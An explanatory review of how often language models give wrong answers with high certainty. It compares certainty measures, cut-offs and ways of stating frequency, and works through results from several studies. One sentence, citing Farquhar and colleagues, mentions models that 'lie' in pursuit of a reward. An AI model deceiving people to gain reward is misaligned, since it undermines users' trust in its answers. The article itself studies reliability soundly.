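# How common high-certainty hallucinations are in language models

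## What a high-certainty hallucination is and how its frequency is stated

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It writes false statements as fluently as true ones, and researchers call a factually wrong answer a hallucination when the model presents it as true. Some hallucinations change each time the model is asked, while others may stay the same. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with the example of a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Many people make that mistake, and a model trained on what people write may repeat it every time.

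A high-certainty hallucination is a hallucination for which a stated certainty measure is above a stated cut-off. A certainty measure is a number, computed from the model or its outputs, that researchers use as a sign of how sure the model is of an answer. One such measure is how often the model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. By this measure, if a model said that Sydney is the capital of Australia all ten times it was asked, the answer would be a high-certainty hallucination. A made-up birthday would not be one if the model gave a different date the second time.

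The definition leaves the measure and the cut-off open because researchers choose them differently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an error only if 15 fresh answers to the same question all repeat it. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) count every wrong answer whose certainty exceeds the average for the model's right answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) look for the cut-off that best separates right answers from wrong ones, then count the wrong answers above it. Published frequencies vary widely, partly because of these choices.

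### From next-word probabilities to certainty

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer should be the same each time. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, answers can vary from run to run, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

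Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) illustrate in *SelfCheckGPT* why these probabilities might track knowledge. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentions Messi gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread thinly over many professions, and whichever word the model picks is likely to be wrong for the John Smith in question.

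Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect some calibration from pretraining, the first stage of training. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p over real text, where p is the probability that the model gives to that text. If a model gave too much total probability to the strings it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the cross-entropy, so a model trained to a minimum does not have this error. This is a weak form of calibration, because the argument covers one threshold rather than the whole range of probabilities. The argument also covers only pretraining. Developers then train their models towards other goals, and Kalai and colleagues warn that calibration may not last through this further training. They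 give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning.

Even perfect calibration would not eliminate high-certainty errors. Of 600 answers that such a model rates at 95%, about 30 would be wrong. A language model's probabilities also describe how likely a piece of text is, so a falsehood that many writers repeat can get a high probability.

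### The certainty measures

Token probability is the cheapest measure, because the model computes it anyway. Researchers reduce an answer's token probabilities to one number in several ways. Simhi and colleagues take the probability of the answer's first token. Tan and colleagues average the logarithms over all the tokens; the plain product would penalise long answers, because it shrinks with every token. Manakul and colleagues also try the least likely token in a sentence. A close relative is entropy, which captures how widely the probability spreads at one position in the text:

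H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. H is zero when one word has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads.

All these numbers combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. A model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", even though both give the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) makes this point and introduces a measure based on it.

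Their measure starts from repeated sampling: put the same question to the model several times with some randomness and compare the answers. The simplest summary is agreement, the fraction of samples that match. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the result is a unanimous error, which Tan and colleagues call a self-consistent error. Semantic entropy goes a step further and measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. A second model sorts the answers into clusters, placing two answers together if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. The entropy formula then runs over clusters c instead of words:

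SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia five times and answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Grouped by meaning, the answers form three clusters with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. Five different cities would give 1.61, the maximum for five samples. Five answers of Canberra would give 0, and so would five answers of Sydney, even though Sydney is wrong.

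This example estimates p(c) by counting the answers in each cluster, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) calls histogram semantic entropy. The alternative adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that the two versions perform about equally well. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier used the unweighted average of −log p(c) over the clusters, and Simhi and colleagues print their formula in that form too. With the shares in the Canberra example, this average is 1.24, while the standard formula gives 0.95. A cut-off from one study may therefore not apply to another, even if both call their measure semantic entropy.

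Clustering can also fail. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 sampled answers by hand, their clustering method was right on 92.7% of those from TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions with reference answers. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters, so a correct answer scored as uncertain.

Stated confidence is the certainty that a model reports when someone asks for it, in words or as a percentage. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true". Xu and colleagues classify it as stated confidence, although the number itself is a token probability.

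Researchers disagree about which measure is best. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probability for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, often halving the calibration error. Other comparisons found the opposite, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) suggests that the result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put the same 100 TriviaQA questions to two models and found that stated confidence was far better than agreement among samples at telling right answers from wrong. This is limited evidence, because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. Agreement did better in the tests in *Measurement Validity and Representation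 Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), but it took about ten times as much computing.

A more basic weakness of stated confidence is that it can be high almost regardless of the answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same answers. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. A wrong answer can therefore count as high-certainty by one measure but not by another.

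### Why detection came to rest on uncertainty

A detector scores how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Manakul and colleagues described the limits of the methods available in early 2023. Checking answers against a database works only for facts in the database, and a classifier trained on a model's internal states needs both access to those states and labelled examples. Token probabilities took fewer resources to use, but ChatGPT did not provide them. Sampling only requires asking the model the same question again.

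Kuhn and colleagues published semantic entropy in February 2023, and SelfCheckGPT followed in March. SelfCheckGPT assumes that a model's samples agree on what it has learned and contradict each other on what it makes up. To test this, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, drew 20 more samples for each, and scored every sentence by how well the samples supported it. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. Token probabilities helped to find these sentences, with a precision-recall score of 83.2 against 73.0 for guessing, and the sampling method did considerably better. This was good evidence for the assumption on the kind of text tested, long biographies that a weaker model filled with invented detail. But the assumption doesn't account for false claims that the training text repeats as often as true ones.

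Farquhar and colleagues brought semantic entropy to a much wider audience when *Nature* published their version of it in June 2024. Across 30 combinations of model and task, their version had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True). AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one.

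Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect a subset of hallucinations that they named confabulations. These are fluent claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the correct protein variant on one run and a neighbouring one on the next, with identical instructions. They distinguished confabulations from cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception from its training data, where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or where its reasoning or generalisation fails systematically. In their view, these cases have different mechanisms despite similar symptoms and need separate treatment. They wrote that the method "does not guarantee factuality" because it does not help with systematic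 errors, and they did not claim that it detects hallucinations in general.

They did, however, conclude that confabulations are a principal category of real errors. They inferred this indirectly. A classifier trained on the models' internal states can in principle catch systematic errors as well as confabulations, but semantic entropy still did better, so systematic errors are presumably the smaller problem. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the classifier was simple and had 400 training examples per dataset, which alone could explain why it did worse. Finding out how many errors are systematic requires counting them, but Tan and colleagues point out that earlier work on consistency-based detectors acknowledged repeated errors without measuring how common they were.

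### Three ways to state the frequency

A count of certain errors needs a denominator. Dividing by all errors gives the share of errors, dividing by all answers gives the share of answers, and dividing by all certain answers, right and wrong together, gives the error rate among certain answers. The choice can reverse a comparison between models. Take two invented models that each answer the same 1,000 questions:

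| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 300 | 100 |
| Certain errors | 90 | 50 |
| Certain right answers | 600 | 850 |
| Share of errors | 30% (90 of 300) | 50% (50 of 100) |
| Share of answers | 9% (90 of 1,000) | 5% (50 of 1,000) |
| Error rate among certain answers | 13% (90 of 690) | 5.6% (50 of 900) |

High-certainty errors make up a larger share of Model B's errors than of Model A's, but Model B is safer by both of the other figures. Its share is larger because it makes about three-quarters fewer uncertain errors than Model A (50 versus 210), while the reduction in certain errors is less than half. The share of answers is the share of errors multiplied by the overall error rate (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 for A, 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 for B), so it can fall while the share of errors rises if the overall error rate falls enough.

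Each figure suits a different reader. The share of errors that are high-certainty matters to someone building a detector based on certainty, because the detector will miss those errors at that cut-off. The share of all answers that are high-certainty errors matters to a user who reads every answer, because it is that user's risk of meeting one. The error rate among certain answers matters to a company that shows customers only those answers. With Model A, this policy withholds 210 errors and 100 right answers, and cuts the error rate from 30% to 13%. With Model B, it withholds 50 errors and 50 right answers, and cuts the error rate only from 10% to 5.6%.

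The share of errors is also the easiest of the three figures to misread, because it ignores correct answers. If a model reports 95% confidence in everything, all of its errors count as high-certainty at any cut-off below 95%. That 100% share reflects a useless certainty measure more than a special class of errors. The error rate among certain answers makes this clear, because it equals the model's ordinary error rate.

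Real models show the same reversal as A and B. Xu and colleagues measured agreement among sampled answers to TriviaQA questions for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The larger model had a lower overall error rate (24.7% against 39.8%). High-certainty hallucinations made up a larger share of its errors (41.9% against 32.1%) but a smaller share of its answers (10.4% against 12.8%). The third figure can't be calculated from these shares because neither gives the number of certain right answers. The cut-off depends on each model's average agreement on right answers, so it differs between the two models, which may account for some of the difference in both shares.

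## Studies that ask the same question many times

The most direct way to find stable errors is to ask a model the same question many times and count the wrong answers it repeats every time. Tan and colleagues tested nine open models from 2024 this way, five from the Qwen2.5 series and four from Meta's Llama 3 series. Sizes in the model names are in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

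Tan and colleagues first had each model answer every question once at temperature zero, so it always picked the most likely token. Llama 3.1 70B then compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal. They dropped the refusals. They checked 300 of the marks by hand and disagreed with one. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error unanimous only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested this pair by pair using a rule from Kuhn and colleagues, which treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other.

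This test is demanding because sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and a single failed pair disqualifies the error. If the software that checks for implication wrongly rejects a pair over a difference in wording, the count of unanimous errors comes out too low. The low temperature raises the count by making the samples more alike. An error that passes is very stable at that temperature, because a model that gave the answer less than 82% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of producing it 15 times in a row.

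### Unanimous errors in small and large models

Tan and colleagues published these counts for TriviaQA. The last column divides the unanimous errors by all errors.

| Model | Unanimous errors | Other errors | Unanimous share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 31.9% |
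| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29.0% |

From the smallest to the largest model in each series, errors that vary from sample to sample fall by more than 60%, while unanimous errors more than triple in the Llama series and double in the Qwen series. Unanimous errors therefore rise from about 5% of all errors to about 30%. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern on SciQ, a set of science questions. They conclude that the number of unanimous errors "remains relatively stable, or even slightly increases" as models grow, and that such errors will therefore remain a problem.

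The TriviaQA counts support a slightly weaker claim, because nearly all of the rise happens among the smallest models. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, unanimous errors fall by 21%, while other errors fall by 54%. In the Qwen series, the count of unanimous errors stays close to 5,000 from 14B upwards. So past a modest size, larger models do not clearly make more unanimous errors, but these errors decline much more slowly than others. Xu and colleagues saw a similar shift between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B with their softer cut-off.

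The figure for Qwen2.5 7B is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Tan and colleagues start a comparison from 4,638 unanimous TriviaQA errors by this model, without explaining why this differs from 6,531. The lower count would make its share about 14%, which would fit better between the shares for the 3B and 14B models.

Tan and colleagues drew the 15 extra samples only for wrong answers, so their data don't show how many right answers were also unanimous. The study can give the share of errors that were unanimous, but not the error rate among unanimous answers.

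### Errors that recur in two of three samples

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) used a much looser test and found much higher shares. It tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which Tan and colleagues also tested, and two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills them in over many steps, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. The questions came from TriviaQA; HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining several facts; and PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying popularity.

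Darshan and colleagues asked each model every question three times and counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained the reference answer. They then took a short answer from the first sentence of each response and compared the short answers by word overlap, which is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, with a cut-off of one half. If at least two of the three answers matched, the hallucination was a majority error, which they call a Ghost. For example, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the reference answer is football.

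The table gives their results. "Hallucinated" is the percentage of questions on which all three answers were wrong. The next two columns give the share of those questions that were majority errors, first by word overlap and then by the stricter test of mutual implication. The last column gives majority errors as a share of all questions, calculated by multiplying the hallucination rate by the word-overlap share.

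| Model | Question set | Hallucinated | Majority errors among these, by word overlap | Majority errors among these, by mutual implication | Majority errors among all questions, by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | TriviaQA | 50.0% | 77.4% | 43.8% | 38.7% |
| LLaDA 8B | HotpotQA | 72.2% | 69.9% | 43.4% | 50.5% |
| LLaDA 8B | PopQA | 61.9% | 65.1% | 19.7% | 40.3% |
| Dream 7B | TriviaQA | 49.5% | 30.3% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
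| Dream 7B | HotpotQA | 75.5% | 28.5% | 11.3% | 21.5% |
| Dream 7B | PopQA | 61.0% | 16.4% | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 36.8% | 76.9% | 41.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 63.2% | 59.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 54.0% | 58.8% | 22.7% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 29.1% | 66.5% | 41.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 71.0% | 62.5% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 49.6% | 65.0% | 56.4% | 32.2% |

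By word overlap, majority errors make up 59% to 77% of hallucinations for three of the models and only 16% to 30% for Dream. Dream and LLaDA hallucinate on almost the same percentage of questions, but Dream's wrong answers change more from one sample to the next. Dream's figures are rough because it answered only 200 questions per set, and its 16.4% on PopQA comes from about 20 questions.

The share depends as much on the matching rule as on the model. Mutual implication gives a lower share than word overlap in all 12 rows, usually by a third or more. Word overlap can merge different answers. For example, it would match "Queen Elizabeth Hospital Birmingham" with "Queen Elizabeth Hospital Gateshead" because they share three of their five distinct words. Mutual implication can separate answers that agree. Darshan and colleagues applied it to the whole first sentence, and two sentences that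 name the same person but add different details don't imply each other. The two columns are probably best read as a high and a low estimate.

Under the stricter rule, the ranking of the models stays the same on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on PopQA LLaDA drops from first place to third, and Llama has more than twice the share of any other model. Darshan and colleagues nevertheless write that the ranking holds. Part of Llama's figure may come from refusals. In one of the majority errors they print for Llama, the question was about the religion of St George's Cathedral, and the model replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and it could not determine which. This counted as a repeated wrong answer because it does not contain the reference answer, although it makes no false claim about the cathedral's religion. A check of refusals covered only LLaDA and Dream, where repeated refusal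 was the main behaviour on at most 2.2% of the questions.

Because three samples is a small number, Darshan and colleagues also drew 18 samples per question from LLaDA for 50 questions in each set. When they relabelled the hallucinations using all 18, about 79% kept their label. The share of samples that gave the most common answer was off by 0.14 on average in a single draw of three, but by 0.009 after averaging over many such draws. The label on any one question is therefore unreliable, but an average over many questions should be much steadier. They did not repeat this check with the other three models.

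### Why the two studies differ so much

Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA questions. By Tan and colleagues' counts, 18.9% of Qwen's errors and 21.3% of Llama's recur. Darshan and colleagues report much higher shares, 76.9% for Qwen and 66.5% for Llama.

Most of the gap probably comes from the number of answers that must agree. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. That answer will appear in at least two of three samples 78% of the time, but in all of 15 samples less than 1% of the time. The matching rule accounts for some of the rest. When two answers match only if each implies the other, a rule Tan and colleagues also used, the figures from Darshan and colleagues fall to 41.5% and 41.2%.

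The studies also define an error differently. Tan and colleagues start from a single wrong answer at temperature zero. Darshan and colleagues require all three samples to be wrong, which excludes any question that the model sometimes gets right. Answers to those questions vary by definition, so excluding them raises the share of errors that recur. Darshan and colleagues' higher temperature (0.8 against 0.5) should have lowered that share.

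### Confidence inside one LLaDA answer

Darshan and colleagues recorded a second certainty measure for LLaDA, the average probability the model gave its tokens as it filled in the blanks.

| Question set | Mean confidence, right answers | Mean confidence, wrong answers | AUROC of confidence | Calibration error | "% high wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.502 | 0.52 | 56.4 |
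| HotpotQA | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.502 | 0.72 | 76.7 |
| PopQA | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.497 | 0.64 | 67.5 |

LLaDA was as confident when wrong as when right. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, an average of 0.95 on wrong answers means that at least 80% of them had a confidence above 0.75. With 0.75 as the cut-off, at least 80% of LLaDA's errors on every question set would therefore be high-certainty hallucinations. The right answers had equally high confidence, so this figure is of little use for understanding the errors themselves.

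Darshan and colleagues do not define the last column, but it is more likely the error rate among high-confidence answers than the share of errors made with high confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If LLaDA was overconfident throughout, subtracting this gap from its mean confidence gives its accuracy, which implies overall error rates of about 57%, 76% and 68%. These are almost exactly the numbers in the column. An uninformative certainty measure would produce that match, because high-confidence answers would be wrong about as often as any others.

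### How often a unanimous answer is wrong

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Semantic Energy* to present a better hallucination detector, but their data can also be used to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong when a model keeps repeating it. They sampled answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B to questions from TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. They then grouped the answers by meaning and looked separately at the questions where all the samples fell into one group.

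They do not print the error rate on these questions directly. They print the scores of semantic entropy as a detector, and the error rate follows from them. Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The precision-recall score of such a detector equals the share of the class it is looking for, as it did for guessing in the SelfCheckGPT experiment. Here the class is correct answers, and Ma and colleagues confirm that the score corresponds to the share of correct responses. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the error rate among unanimous answers:

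| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 24.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23.0% | 14.1% |

The other scores fit this reading, since the AUROC is exactly 50% in all four cases, as expected when every question gets the same score. Ma and colleagues also write that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that repeat the same meaning are wrong, which agrees with the 44.2%.

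These are error rates among high-certainty answers, so they can't be compared with the shares of errors from the other two studies. They also depend on how many samples had to agree, and Ma and colleagues' worked example uses only five. Unanimous answers from Qwen3-8B were right three times out of four on TriviaQA, but only slightly more than half the time on Chinese SimpleQA.

### Whether models share the same stable errors

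If every model made the same unanimous errors, a second model couldn't help catch them. Tan and colleagues took the unanimous errors of Qwen2.5 7B and counted how often five other models also made a unanimous error with the same meaning.

| Second model | TriviaQA (of 4,638) | SciQ (of 952) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 311 (7%) | 127 (13%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 639 (14%) | 273 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 657 (14%) | 213 (22%) |
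| Llama 3.2 3B | 409 (9%) | 194 (20%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 251 (5%) | 151 (16%) |

In the first version of the paper, Tan and colleagues also reported that Llama 3.1 70B made the same unanimous error on 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. They conclude from such figures that these errors are mostly specific to one model.

The number of unanimous errors stays roughly level as Qwen models grow, but the errors are mostly different ones. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 72B unanimously repeats only 14% of the 7B model's unanimous errors. Larger models seem to stop making most of the smaller models' unanimous errors, or at least make them less consistently, but they make new unanimous errors.

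Even when the overlap is low, the second model may have been wrong on the remaining questions too, either by making a different mistake or by making the same mistake in only 14 of 15 samples. Even a 5% overlap is probably far more than coincidence would produce, because a free-text question has a huge number of possible wrong answers. Some unanimous errors must have a common source, such as a misconception in text that both developers used for training.

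In Darshan and colleagues' data, LLaDA and Dream answered the same 600 questions, and LLaDA made a majority error on 275 of them. Dream also made a majority error on 67 of these 275, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. It gave varying wrong answers on 181 and the reference answer at least once on only 27. So when one model gets a question wrong, the other usually does too, but they differ in whether they repeat the same wrong answer. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, for example, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

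Multiple-choice tests show more agreement, because they offer only a few wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice or numeric. For each pair of models, they compared every run of one with every run of the other and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. The same error therefore counts 25 times if both models make it in all five runs, but only once if each model makes it once. They corrected for chance by using the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong option. On the resulting scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

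The average was about 0.14, both for the pairs whose free-text answers were closest in meaning and for those furthest apart. If chance would give 10% agreement, a score of 0.14 corresponds to about 23% agreement, which is a modest excess. The score covers all errors, stable or not, but it suggests that two models from different developers are not independent checks on each other, even when their writing looks different.

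When nearly all models agree on a wrong answer, the error is more likely to be in the benchmark. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models answered 160 of the questions incorrectly. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would be expected to pick the most popular option. In six of the seven cases, the reference answer was wrong or the question had more than one correct option.

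### Why a wrong answer recurs

Repeated sampling measures how stable an answer is under one wording of the question, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Tan and colleagues looked for causes in individual cases and found two kinds. One model answered aluminium when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, but the reference answer is magnesium. They found blogs and informal articles that make the same claim, so the model may have learned it from text like that. Another error was naming the new moon instead of the full moon as the phase when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun. Tan and colleagues attribute this mistake to confusion between two closely related concepts.

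These explanations are plausible, but Tan and colleagues say they would need the full training data to confirm them. Darshan and colleagues used PopQA to test whether the popularity of a question's subject predicted which hallucinations would be majority errors. It did not, and the AUROC of 0.41 was worse than guessing. They offer other explanations as hypotheses, for example that a diffusion model settles on an answer too early. Their comparison of LLaDA and Dream shows that the question alone does not decide whether an error recurs. But the comparison cannot separate what the two models learned from how their software draws samples, and the diffusion software had no temperature setting that Darshan and colleagues could have used to make the sampling comparable.

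A stable error doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer. A model that gets the moon question wrong 16 times might still describe a full moon correctly if asked what one is. Sampling the same prompt 16 times can't reveal this, because any wording that leads the model towards "new moon" is present every time. To find out, researchers have to change the question and see whether the same model then gets it right.

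## Studies that score a model's confidence in its wrong answers

Agreement among samples is only one measure of certainty. Xu and colleagues scored every wrong answer with five measures, so their results show how much the frequency of high-certainty errors depends on the measure used.

### Five scores for each answer

Xu and colleagues used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Each model answered each question once, always picking the most likely token, and the researchers marked the answer as right, wrong or a refusal. They then measured the model's confidence in the answer by token probability, agreement among samples, P(True) and two forms of stated confidence. In the one-step form, the model gives a percentage along with its answer. In the two-step form, it gives the percentage in response to a second request that includes the answer. To measure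 agreement, they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, but they do not state how many.

The cut-off for each measure is the mean score of the model's right answers on the same question set. Xu and colleagues use the term "delusions" for wrong answers that score above the cut-off. The table shows the five models in their main comparison on TriviaQA. Each cell gives delusions as a percentage of wrong answers, with the percentage of all answers in brackets.

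| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 25.5 (7.3) | 20.8 (8.3) | 31.7 (14.6) | 32.2 (5.6) | 23.4 (5.8) |
| Agreement | 20.1 (5.8) | 32.1 (12.8) | 17.1 (7.9) | 53.2 (9.2) | 41.9 (10.4) |
| P(True) | 35.3 (10.2) | 48.6 (19.4) | 42.5 (19.6) | 77.8 (13.5) | 71.9 (17.8) |
| Stated, one step | 62.0 (17.8) | 77.8 (31.0) | 91.8 (42.3) | 38.8 (6.7) | 29.8 (7.4) |
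| Stated, two steps | 69.1 (19.9) | 76.7 (30.6) | 92.0 (42.4) | 67.9 (11.8) | 28.1 (7.0) |
| Overall error rate | 28.8 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 17.4 | 24.7 |

The measures give very different rates for the same answers. Of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers, 20.8% are high-certainty by token probability and 77.8% by one-step stated confidence, so at least 57% of its errors count under one measure but not the other. For Mistral 7B, the rates range from 17.1% by agreement to 92.0% by two-step stated confidence. Xu and colleagues write that stated confidence gives much higher rates than the other measures, but in their table that holds only for the three small models. For the two large ones, P(True) gives the highest rate. They also write that Qwen2.5 72B's rates reach 79.1%, but the highest in their table is 71.9%.

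The effect of model size also depends on the measure. When certainty is measured by agreement, high-certainty errors make up a larger share of all errors in the larger models of both families. As a share of all answers, they fall with size for Qwen but rise for Llama, from 5.8% to 9.2%, so a user of the 70B model would see more of them, even though it makes about 40% fewer errors in total. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, counted a fifth fewer unanimous errors in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 8B model. The difference could be because Xu and colleagues' larger Llama is a later release, version 3.3, or because their cut-off for high certainty changes from model to model.

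On Natural Questions, the share of errors made with high agreement again rises with model size for Llama (24.5% to 56.2%) but falls for Qwen (31.5% to 21.7%). On TriviaQA, the share rises with size when measured by agreement but falls when measured by stated confidence, with Qwen's one-step share dropping from 77.8% to 29.8%. By token probability, the share is only slightly higher for the larger models. The idea that larger models make more of their errors with high certainty is therefore well supported by P(True), but agreement gives it mixed support and the other measures give it little.

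### What the cut-off measures

The mean score of a model's right answers is a reasonable cut-off when scores are spread out, but it becomes erratic when most scores cluster near the top, as stated confidence often does. If a model states 95% for 90 of its 100 right answers and 50% for the other ten, the mean is 90.5%, and every wrong answer stated at 95% counts as high-certainty. If it states 100% for those ten instead, the mean rises to 95.5% and none of the 95% errors counts, although the wrong answers have not changed. In the first case, 90% of the right answers are also above the cut-off, so being above it is not unusual.

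Agreement has a similar problem, because it can take only a few values. With ten samples, a cutoff at a mean of 0.88 includes errors that nine samples share, while a cutoff at a mean of 0.92 includes only errors that all ten share. Agreement is also calculated for the most common sampled answer, which may not be the answer that Xu and colleagues marked.

A second version of the analysis replaces each answer's score with its rank among all of the model's answers. Ranking keeps the answers in the same order, so any change in the result comes from the cut-off. For P(True) on TriviaQA, the high-certainty share of errors drops by more than half, from 77.8% to 31.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 71.9% to 35.7% for Qwen2.5 72B.

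Ranks also have a known chance level. If a measure were unrelated to correctness, right and wrong answers would have the same average rank, and about half of the errors would be above it. By token probability, the ranked share is between 22% and 28% for all five models on TriviaQA, and the unranked share is between 21% and 32%. The token-probability share is probably the most dependable figure in the study, because it changes little with the cut-off or the model. One-step stated confidence still gives 77.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and 90.9% for Mistral after ranking, far above half, probably because ranking can't separate answers with the same stated percentage.

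A fixed cut-off avoids some of these problems. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports, and counted an answer as confident only if eight fresh samples all agreed with each other. Qwen3 8B was 69.9% accurate and was confident in 82% of its answers. It was confidently wrong in 19% of its answers, which is about 63% of its errors and about 23% of its confident answers. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate, at 60.1%, but it was confident in only 36% of its answers. It was confidently wrong in just 5% of its answers, which is about 13% of its errors and 14% of its confident answers. Gemma 2 9B was confidently wrong in 14% of its answers. On TAT-QA, another financial set on which all three models were more accurate, they were confidently wrong in 4% to 7% of their answers.

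The same cut-off therefore gave very different results for models of almost the same size. In *HACK* (2025), high-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of wrong answers to questions that the same model can be shown to answer correctly. The share varied with the certainty measure, model and prompt, but such errors remained over a range of cut-offs.

### Averaging several measures

If the measures disagree, combining them might exclude errors that score high on only one. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores from token probability, agreement and P(True), in pairs and all together, and applied the same rule to the averages. They report that for Qwen2.5 72B the high-certainty share of errors fell from 71.9% to 33.5%.

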